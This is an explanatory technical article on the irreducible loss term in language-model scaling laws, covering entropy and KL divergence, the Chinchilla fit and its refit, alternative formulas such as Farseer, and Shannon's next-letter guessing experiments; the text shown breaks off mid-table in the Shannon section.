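# The irreducible loss term in scaling laws: what it does and does not imply

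## What the irreducible loss term is

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Researchers score these probabilities with a number called the loss, where lower is better. The loss falls along smooth curves as they increase the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power used for training. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Many scaling laws include a constant, called the irreducible loss, that the loss approaches but never falls below as these quantities grow.

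People usually interpret the irreducible loss term as the randomness of the text itself, since even a perfect predictor cannot always predict which of several good words a writer will pick. But the name can refer to either a property of the text or the output of a regression, and whether this interpretation is right depends on which is meant. Distinguishing the two takes a little information theory.

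### Loss on a short sentence

A model reads text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it processes long stretches of text and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Only the probability of the token that actually came next enters the loss, as minus its logarithm. Here is the calculation for "She put the kettle on", with made-up probabilities:

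| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | put | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| She put | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| She put the | kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| She put the kettle | on | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four losses add up to 8.52, so the average is 2.13 nats per token. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the average is 3.07 bits per token. Papers also call the average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that always assigned equal probability to 8.4 tokens, including the correct one, would have the same loss.

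Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total of 8.52 is minus the log of the probability of the whole continuation (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0002). The total therefore depends only on that probability, while the average also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If another tokeniser split "kettle" into three pieces and the model still gave the whole continuation a probability of 0.0002, the 8.52 nats would be divided among six tokens and the loss would fall to 1.42 per token, even though the prediction was no better. To compare models with different tokenisers, researchers often divide by bytes instead. The continuation has 18 bytes, counting spaces, so its loss is 0.68 bits per byte under either tokeniser.

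### Entropy, the lowest average loss

Suppose the text is a record of fair coin tosses. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every toss. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats when heads comes up and 2.30 when tails does, for an average of 1.20. The lowest possible average is 0.69 nats, which is the entropy of the coin.

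A biased coin is easier to predict. If it lands heads nine times in ten, its entropy is 0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) = 0.325 nats, and only a predictor with exactly the right probability reaches it:

| Probability the predictor gives to heads | Average loss (nats) | Excess over entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.409 | 0.084 |

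A predictor's loss can fall below the entropy by chance. If the biased coin lands heads on ten straight tosses, the predictor in the last row has a loss of 0.02 per toss. The limit applies to the average loss over everything the source could produce.

The proof is short. Write p(x) for the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) for the predictor's probability. The average loss is

L = Σ p(x) ln(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) ln(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

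The sum with only p in it is the entropy, H(p). The sum with p(x)/q(x) in it is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence from p to q, the extra loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities. It cannot be negative: since ln z is never more than z − 1, minus the KL divergence is Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), which is at most Σ (q(x) − p(x)), and that is at most zero because probabilities sum to one. It equals zero only when q matches p everywhere. So

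loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence.

In text, the true probabilities p depend on what came before, so the entropy and the KL divergence both become averages over contexts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the identity in this form and notes that it is exact for any model. The identity assumes nothing about scaling. Training changes the model's probabilities q, and therefore the KL divergence, but not p, which is a property of the source. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) attributes the entropy of language to the many possible choices human writers have for the next word.

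Both parts of the loss can be computed for a coin of known bias, but nobody knows p for text, so a measured loss on text is the sum of two unknowns. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* notes that one cannot tell from the loss on a single word how much of it any predictor would have incurred and how much is the model's own error. The paper suggests asking humans, and experiments in which people guess the next letter do estimate the entropy that way. Scaling laws offer another method, which is to train many models and see what value their losses approach.

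### The formula and its shape

The most widely used scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted by regression to the measured losses of many training runs. The paper explains each term through a theoretical decomposition of the loss. E is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on the full distribution of text, which the paper also calls the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, since even the best setting of N parameters cannot represent the true probabilities exactly. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and only once. This fit gave the well-known value of E,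 1.69 nats per token.

The exponents α and β determine how fast the penalties shrink. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, quotes the Chinchilla values as about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. At these values, halving the parameter penalty takes roughly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes roughly twelve times as many tokens. Enlarging the model alone does not change B/D^β, so the loss gets close to E only if parameters and tokens both increase.

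Scaling plots normally have logarithmic axes. Without E, the power law A/N^α is a straight line on these axes, because log(A/N^α) = log A − α log N. With E, the line flattens toward E as scale increases. For example, if E is 2 and the rest of the loss starts at 2 and halves with every tenfold increase in scale, the total loss is 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, and progress appears to be stalling. Subtracting E leaves 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, which is a straight line on the same axes. The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss, and if E is the entropy, the reducible loss is the KL divergence.

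Leaving out the constant also distorts the rest of the fit. A straight line through the first two losses in that example would have an exponent of 0.12, while the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.30. Liu argues that early scaling laws for language had biased exponents because they in effect set the constant to zero.

### Where the constant came from

Curves that level off at a constant are older than language models of this kind. In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to know which image classifiers to train at length. In *Learning Curves*, they modelled the test error as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples, and the training error as rising toward the same value a from below. The average of the two errors then gives a, and their difference is a straight line on log-log axes. From runs on up to 12,000 handwritten digits, they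 predicted that a modified network would have less than half the error of an older one at 60,000 digits. The full training run took about three weeks, and its results agreed well with the prediction.

Their constant a depended on the classifier as well as the digits, since they could change it by adjusting a penalty on the size of the classifier's weights. In a companion paper, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang separated the error that one machine approaches with unlimited data from the error due to noise in the data. They estimated the asymptote for machines of growing capacity and looked for the point where it stopped falling. They tried this on forecasts of trouble in long-distance telephone lines, a task where always answering "no trouble" was wrong 33% of the time. The asymptote settled at about 24% for neural networks and 25% for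 a quite different kind of learner, and they conjectured that no machine could do better than about 25%.

The agreement between two kinds of learner is decent evidence that the limit came from the data. But the team averaged the 15-minute error records into daily means before training, so the 25% limit applies to predictors given daily means. The limit might well have been lower with finer records of the same lines.

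Two decades later, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu studied learning curves for deep networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), and again there were two different constants. When they trained a translation model of fixed size on more and more data, its error followed a power law plus a constant, which they described as the error of a model family that has exhausted its capacity. In speech recognition, similarly, a model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until around 860. A larger model removes this kind of plateau. Separately, they sketched a final "irreducible error region" where no model could improve further, because of randomness in the data and flaws such as wrong labels. They had seen that region only in toy problems. A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), kept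 the sketch but had no fitted value for irreducible error, so it took estimates from earlier studies and from experts.

OpenAI's first scaling laws for language, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), were pure power laws with no constant term. The paper acknowledged that the trends must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy. Two of the trends contradicted each other when extrapolated far beyond the models of the time, and the paper conjectured that the point where they crossed might give a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

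The modern names come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, published later that year by Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020). They trained models to predict images, video and the answers to mathematics problems piece by piece, and fitted the losses with a power law plus a constant. They called the constant the irreducible loss and identified it with the entropy, and called the power law the reducible loss and identified it with the KL divergence. For language they reused existing results and got no usable constant, and they wrote that even the largest models of 2020 did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language.

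### The entropy of the data and the fitted floor

Henighan and colleagues identified the irreducible loss with the entropy of the true data distribution. They stated that this holds only if the model would match that distribution exactly given unlimited data, and then unlimited model size and compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). Otherwise some KL divergence remains, and the fitted constant includes it.

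The entropy of the data is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach on a given source of text, with a given tokenisation and context length. It exists whether or not anyone trains a model. The fitted floor, E, is the number a regression returns for a particular set of training runs. E may equal the entropy, or exceed it because the trained models share some shortcoming that scale does not remove. It may also be too high or too low because the runs stopped too far from the floor to locate it. According to Liu, the floor contains at least the average entropy of the next token.

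The image experiments are good evidence that the fitted irreducible loss can be close to the entropy of the data. For photographs shrunk to 8×8 pixels, a fit over compute gave an irreducible loss of 602 nats per image, and a fit over dataset size gave 599. Models with around a billion parameters came within a few nats of these values.

Henighan and colleagues pointed out that the answers to mathematics problems have zero entropy, because the correct answer follows from the question. Their fits still gave positive loss floors of 0.28 nats per token over model size and 0.14 over compute. Some loss probably remained because the test problems were harder than those in training, and the training settings may have distorted the compute fit.

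Even when a fitted floor is a good estimate of an entropy, one has to ask which entropy. The same study encoded one collection of photographs in five ways. Three used raw pixels at different resolutions, and two used a learned compression that replaces patches of a 64×64 image with codes from a fixed list. The floors below come from the fits over compute:

| Encoding | Tokens per image | Floor per token (nats) | Floor per image (nats) |
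|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 pixels | 192 | 3.13 | 602 |
| 16×16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.21 | 6,806 |
| 64×64, compressed to 256 codes | 256 | 4.09 | 1,047 |
| 64×64, compressed to 1,024 codes | 1,024 | 3.17 | 3,246 |

Among the raw-pixel versions, the irreducible loss per token falls as resolution rises, while the irreducible loss per image rises steeply. A sharper image contains more to predict, but each pixel is easier to predict because its neighbours are closer. The compressed versions discard detail, along with the randomness in it.

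A model whose loss is close to the irreducible loss can also still have much to learn. At 32×32 pixels, models with more than ten million parameters were already near the irreducible loss. When Henighan and colleagues retrained these models to classify images, accuracy kept improving with model size well past that point. They concluded that much of the meaningful information lies in the last few bits.

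### Why the entropy falls as context grows

The entropy of text also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. Suppose a source writes either ABABAB… or BABABA…, each with probability one half. With no context, A and B are equally likely at any position, so the entropy is 0.69 nats per letter. If the predictor is given the previous letter, that letter determines the next one, so the entropy of the same source is zero.

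On average, extra context lowers the entropy of the next token or leaves it unchanged. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how fast this entropy falls in real text as context grows. Write H_n for the entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. Counting how often each context occurs is impractical because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they instead trained language models from scratch on growing amounts of text and recorded the loss separately for each n. Since loss is entropy plus a KL divergence that cannot be negative, each loss is an upper bound on H_n. The bounds tightened with more training data, and for short contexts they settled onto a common curve.

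That curve fell as a power of n, with an exponent of 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.265 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Several kinds of model gave nearly the same curve, which supports the authors' view that it reflects the text rather than the models. If the distance between H_n and its final value shrinks at these rates, each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the remaining distance for the stories and about a sixth for Wikipedia.

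The final value is the entropy rate, the entropy per token when the context is unlimited. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) uses this rate as the floor in scaling laws and reports that estimates from a compression program show a similar slow approach to it in gigabyte-sized collections across very different languages. A model with a finite context window has a higher floor. If the window holds T tokens, the model makes some predictions with one token of context, some with two, and so on up to T, so its lowest possible loss is the average of H_1 to H_T. That average drops as the window gets longer.

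Cagnetta and colleagues go further and argue that context explains much of the ordinary improvement from more data. Training can reveal a link between two tokens only if the link stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training tokens. Links weaken with distance, so more data makes longer stretches of context usable. For TinyStories, their measurements imply that ten times the data extends the usable context by a factor of about 3.7. They used these properties of the text alone to predict how fast loss should fall with data, with exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, and the losses of the trained models were consistent with both. On this account, the loss of a model trained on little data is above the entropy rate mainly because the model cannot yet use distant text. The usable context in these experiments reached only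 a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the pattern continues in models with windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimated a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models, all given 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss any of them reached under those settings was 0.638, by Kimi-K2-Base, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) from the Chinese company Moonshot. The paper repeats its calculations with each number as the assumed floor. The entropy of its test text at 512 bytes of context cannot be above 0.638, apart from sampling error, because a model has already achieved that loss. The estimate of how far below 0.638 it lies depends on the extrapolation, and the entropy could be lower with more context.

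## The Chinchilla fit: where the number 1.69 comes from

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. One of their methods was a regression that included an irreducible loss term, and the value of 1.69 nats per token was a by-product of that fit. Other researchers have since repeated the regression on DeepMind's training runs and obtained values of 1.82 and 1.89, although all three fits give nearly the same losses for the models DeepMind trained.

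### Over 400 models and five constants

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They drew the text from a DeepMind collection in fixed proportions: 45% from a large set of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 10% from C4 (a public set of web pages), 4% from code and 1% from Wikipedia. A loss floor fitted to these runs is specific to that mixture and to DeepMind's tokeniser.

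"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best division of compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D) in three ways. The first used the training curves to find which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second compared models of different sizes at nine fixed budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The third, which is the only one that estimates the floor, E, fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs.

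To justify the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into parts. Let f* be the best possible predictor, f_N the best predictor that a network with N parameters could represent, and f the model that training actually produces. Then

L(f) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f) − L(f_N)].

This is always true because the added terms cancel. L(f*) is the entropy of the text. Replacing the two brackets with A/N^α and B/D^β requires assumptions. The first bracket shrinks to zero only if ever larger networks of this type can come arbitrarily close to the best predictor. The second bracket is assumed to depend only on the number of tokens, not on model size. If either assumption is wrong, E need not equal the entropy.

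The regression compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It used a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few outliers cannot dominate the fit. The change from quadratic to linear came at an error of about 0.1%. With a higher threshold, the formula fit the runs that used little compute too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. Because a search over five constants can get stuck in a poor solution, the team ran it from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result, which was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

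A loss of 1.69 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 5.4 tokens. The loss scale in the figure showing the runs spans 2.00 to 5.00 nats, so E is at least 0.3 nats below the losses used to fit it.

### Why the earlier advice on model size failed

Two years before, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had given different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their formula for loss was

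L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

where N_c, D_c and the exponents are fitted constants. It has no floor. They recommended spending most new compute on size. With ten times the compute, one should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this, and several of the largest models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, trained on about 300 billion tokens each.

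Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. They tested this at 10^21 FLOP by training a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size the OpenAI formula recommended, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model reached a lower loss. At full scale, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as Gopher and outperformed it on a large range of tasks.

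It is tempting to blame the missing floor. But in the Chinchilla formula the best division of compute does not depend on E. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so for a fixed budget D equals C/(6N). Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero removes the constant E and leaves

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is training compute. This ratio stays constant as compute grows if α and β are equal. Leaving the irreducible loss term out of the fit can affect the recommended ratio only by distorting the fitted exponents.

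One explanation for the disagreement, proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues, is the learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how large a step training takes at each update, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through, when the steps were still large. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more tokens than they did, and the best number of tokens seemed to grow slowly with compute.

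Another cause is that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter count. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song approximate the total as N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N is the count without embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but only about 3% of one with 1.58 billion. Going from 1 million to 10 million non-embedding parameters multiplies the total by only about 3.5, so leaving out embeddings exaggerates how much small models grow.

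Pearce and Song tested whether this was enough to produce the OpenAI result. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial losses for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. Then they fitted a power law for the best model size as a function of compute. The exponent was close to OpenAI's 0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had found about 0.5. The same formula can therefore produce either exponent, depending on the size of the models and whether embeddings are counted. The 0.73 exponent describes small models, in which embeddings are a significant share of the parameters, and stops applying once that share becomes negligible.

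Experiments with real training runs support this account. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small two-layer models with a context of 100 tokens. When they counted all parameters, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate. When they left out embeddings, the exponent for model size was 0.742. They found this difference without changing the learning-rate schedule. Their results match OpenAI's only roughly, since their exponent for tokens was 0.386 and OpenAI's was 0.27. The learning rate may also matter more in deeper models. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), Porian and colleagues traced further parts of the gap to how researchers count FLOP, the warm-up period at the start of training, and settings that need different tuning at different scales.

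### The refit

The fitted formula that gave 1.69 also implied that a model like Chinchilla should get about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods, on overlapping sets of runs, gave about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation, set out to repeat the regression. They did not have DeepMind's table of results, so they recovered 245 runs from a published figure. They read the model size and compute from each dot's position, and the loss, to within about 0.01 nats, from its colour.

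Five of the runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. The team left these out of its main fit and reported a second fit that included them. The original constants below are the more precise values the team found in the Chinchilla paper's source file. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Constant | Original | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
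| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) | 463.3 (145.0) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their optimiser had stopped before it reached the best constants. An optimiser stops when further steps no longer improve its score by more than a preset amount. They had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the score hundreds of times smaller, so the improvements fell below that amount too early.

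The same mistake made the error bars too narrow. The original team estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of its runs and measuring how much the results varied. The optimiser stopped early on every sample, close to where it had started, so the results hardly varied. The reported range for the exponent that governs the best model size was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about fifty times as wide, and calculated that a range as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 training runs.

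Their refit also resolves the puzzle over tokens per parameter, because it recommends about 20, in line with the other two methods. The regression did not use that ratio as an input, so the agreement is good evidence for the new constants. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same recovered data with their own procedure and obtained an E of 1.8172, which matches the refit's value to four decimal places.

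The standard error of 0.03 for E covers only the variation expected from a different sample of runs, assuming the formula is correct. Putting back the five excluded outlier runs, 2% of the data, raises E by 0.07, more than twice that error. These runs had some of the highest losses in the set, far above any plausible value of E. They raise E because they steepen the fitted data term, which makes it smaller at large scale, and E has to increase to make up the difference.

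The estimate of E also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to DeepMind's runs on C4 alone, with α and β forced to be equal, whose constants give an E of about 1.87.

### One model, three distances to the floor

Chinchilla itself shows how much these differences matter. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the rounded constants from the body of the original paper give

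L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94,

where 0.083 is the penalty for limited size and 0.163 the penalty for limited data. The reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats. The refit to 240 runs gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.97,

with a reducible loss of 0.16. The total has changed by less than 2% and the reducible loss by more than a third.

Some of this comes from rounding. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 15% here because D is so large. With the unrounded original constants, the total is 1.92 and the reducible loss is 0.23, so the refit still lowers the reducible loss by 31%. Almost all of the reduction is in the data penalty, which falls by nearly half. This drop in the data penalty is also why the advice on tokens per parameter changed. At the best division of compute, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the refit makes both about 0.028, while the original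 constants give 0.029 and 0.041, which would mean DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more data.

The next table extends the comparison to a run within the range of DeepMind's experiments and to one far beyond it. Each cell gives the predicted loss in nats per token, with the reducible part in brackets.

| Run | Original, unrounded | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
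| 5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.20 (0.51) | 2.22 (0.40) | 2.23 (0.34) |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.92 (0.23) | 1.97 (0.16) | 2.01 (0.12) |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.79 (0.10) | 1.88 (0.06) | 1.94 (0.05) |

For the smallest run, the predicted losses differ by about 0.03 nats, even though the floors differ by 0.20. DeepMind's runs constrain the loss at that scale much better than they constrain the floor. The disagreement about total loss grows with scale. Calculations that start from a model's distance to the floor are affected more, because the three estimates of that distance for Chinchilla already differ by almost a factor of two.

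### How the floor and the exponents trade off

Over a limited range, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor looks much like one that falls slowly towards a low floor. E and the exponents can therefore rise together without making the fit much worse. In the refits, E rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89 as β rises from 0.28 to 0.37 to 0.45.

Fixing the floor at zero is the extreme case. Barkeshli and colleagues took six models from Pythia, a family of open models all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text, and fitted loss against model size with and without a constant. Dropping the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. Six points are few for a curve with three constants, and adding a constant would improve the fit somewhat anyway. Still, the example shows that an exponent means little without the floor fitted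 alongside it. If the Chinchilla formula holds, the constant in this fit is higher than the entropy, because it includes the extra loss from training on only 300 billion tokens.

Constants that fit the same runs equally well can give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of published runs, including 123 of DeepMind's. For each set, they ran the standard regression, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The compute predicted for a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better optimisation would narrow these ranges, since the standard regression's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the smallest possible, but it might not narrow them enough. On artificial data designed to be ambiguous, two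 fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are so large because the curve is nearly flat close to the floor, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The two main versions of the Chinchilla fit show the same effect. Reaching a loss of 1.90 with 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.1×10^24 FLOP under the original constants and about 2.1×10^25 under the refit, or 19 times as much.

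The formula itself may also be wrong in ways that better constants cannot fix. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. When it is fitted only to the low-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. Barkeshli and colleagues found a likely reason by fitting a separate curve to each model size in the DeepMind data. The data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a few outliers, whereas the Chinchilla formula uses a single value for all sizes. The separate curves had less than a fifth of the formula's squared error, though they also had many more constants to adjust.

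### A formula with almost no floor

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, developed a formula to account for this variation. They trained about 1,000 models and measured how much each one gained from additional data by subtracting its loss at √2 × D tokens from its loss at D tokens. The subtraction cancels the floor and the penalty for model size, so under the Chinchilla formula the result should be the same for models of every size, but it varied systematically with size.

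Their alternative, called Farseer, lets both B and β depend on N:

L(N, D) = exp(a₃N^γ + b₃) + exp(a₂N^β + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₁N^α + b₁)).

The product on the right is the data penalty. The term before it is the loss a model of size N would approach with unlimited data, and it combines E and A/N^α from the Chinchilla formula. Farseer has nine constants, compared with Chinchilla's five, and none of them is a separate irreducible loss like E.

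Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to small models and predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. Across all their tests outside the fitted range, the average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. *Skaling* (2026) uses the same runs to test another formula in which size and data interact. When fitted to the full set of runs, this formula was only slightly more accurate than Chinchilla's at the most distant points. When fitted to a sparser, L-shaped selection, its error at those points was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. The choice of formula seems to matter most when the runs cover little of the range.

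The two formulas can give very different floors for the same data. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193. The Farseer formula gave a limit of 0.0000008, which is zero for practical purposes. Yet the average errors on the 117 runs were similar, at 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer. The team then trained three more models as a test, each with about twice as much compute as the largest run in the fit:

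| Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Chinchilla prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.266 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.262 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.256 | 0.263 |

Farseer's predictions were closer each time, and the Chinchilla predictions were always 1.7% to 3.5% too high. This is some evidence that 0.2193 is too high a floor for code, or at least that the Chinchilla curve flattens too early.

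The Farseer fit is much weaker evidence that the floor is zero. In the fitted formula, the exponent on D shrinks towards zero as models grow, so a sufficiently large model would need hardly any data. For a model with a trillion parameters, the published constants give a loss of about 0.08 after a billion tokens, less than a third of the lowest loss in the table, and ten thousand times as much data would lower it only slightly. That is implausible for a real model, and the near-zero limit comes from the same part of the formula.

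Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for a floor near zero. In any finite collection of code, almost every stretch of 4,095 tokens occurs only once, so within that collection it fully determines the next token, and the entropy is zero. This is true for a model that has memorised the collection and is tested on it, but their experiments measured loss on separate code that the models had not seen. A programmer writing new code can still choose between several reasonable names for a variable, even if no one has written the preceding 4,095 tokens before, and the entropy that limits loss on new code includes that choice.

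A larger run could show which fit predicts better. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla fit predicts a loss of about 0.24 and the Farseer fit about 0.20. The team had only about 900 billion tokens of code, and repeating them would complicate the comparison. But training a model of the same size once on those 900 billion tokens would still be a useful test, because the predictions would be about 0.25 and 0.23, a difference of 8%, which is well above the errors in the table.

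A measured loss below 0.2193 would prove that the Chinchilla floor is too high, but we still wouldn't know whether the true floor is 0.15, 0.05 or zero. If the loss stayed above 0.2193, that would not show that the floor is 0.2193.

Testing the floors themselves requires data with a known entropy. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks through a network of 8,192 points, where each step goes to a neighbouring point, all equally likely. The entropy of such a walk can be calculated from the number of neighbours each point has. Fitting both formulas to training runs on such data would show which, if either, recovers the correct floor.

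## People guessing the next letter: the floor compared with human prediction

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter by having a person guess a book letter by letter. He was using the person to measure the text, but discussions of the irreducible loss still cite his estimate, sometimes as if it were a level of human performance that models approach. People are not especially good at predicting text, and by 2022 small language models were better at it.

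### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon's earlier estimates came from tables of letter frequencies. If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.8 bits per letter. Accounting for each letter's frequency lowers this to 4.03, and knowing the two preceding letters lowers it to 3.1. There were no tables for longer sequences, so Shannon turned to readers, who know a lot about which letters tend to follow which.

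In the simplest version of the game, the subject guessed each letter once and then learned the right answer. They got 89 of 129 letters right, and most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a fuller version, the subject kept guessing until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

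The list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical copy of the subject could recover the text by making the same guesses and stopping at the recorded count for each letter. The list is easier to analyse, since most of its entries are 1.

However, guess counts show only the order in which someone ranks the letters. As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, the player is trying to name the right letter, not to estimate its probability, which is why Shannon got bounds and not a direct estimate. Suppose the right letter comes on the first guess 80% of the time, on the second 10% and on the third 10%. At least two kinds of text would give these results:

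- Every letter is equally hard, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three best guesses. The entropy is 0.92 bits per letter.
- 70% of letters are certain, and the other 30% are three-way ties. The first guess is right for all of the certain letters and a third of the ties, which again makes 80%. The entropy is 0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 bits per letter.

Shannon proved that these are the two extremes. If q_i is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on guess i, then

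Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ Σ q_i log₂(1/q_i).

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and let the subject consult frequency tables and a dictionary. A similar test gave the subject 100 letters of context. Some of the results, in bits per letter:

| Letters already known | Right on first guess | Lower bound | Upper bound |
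|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from frequency tables) | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
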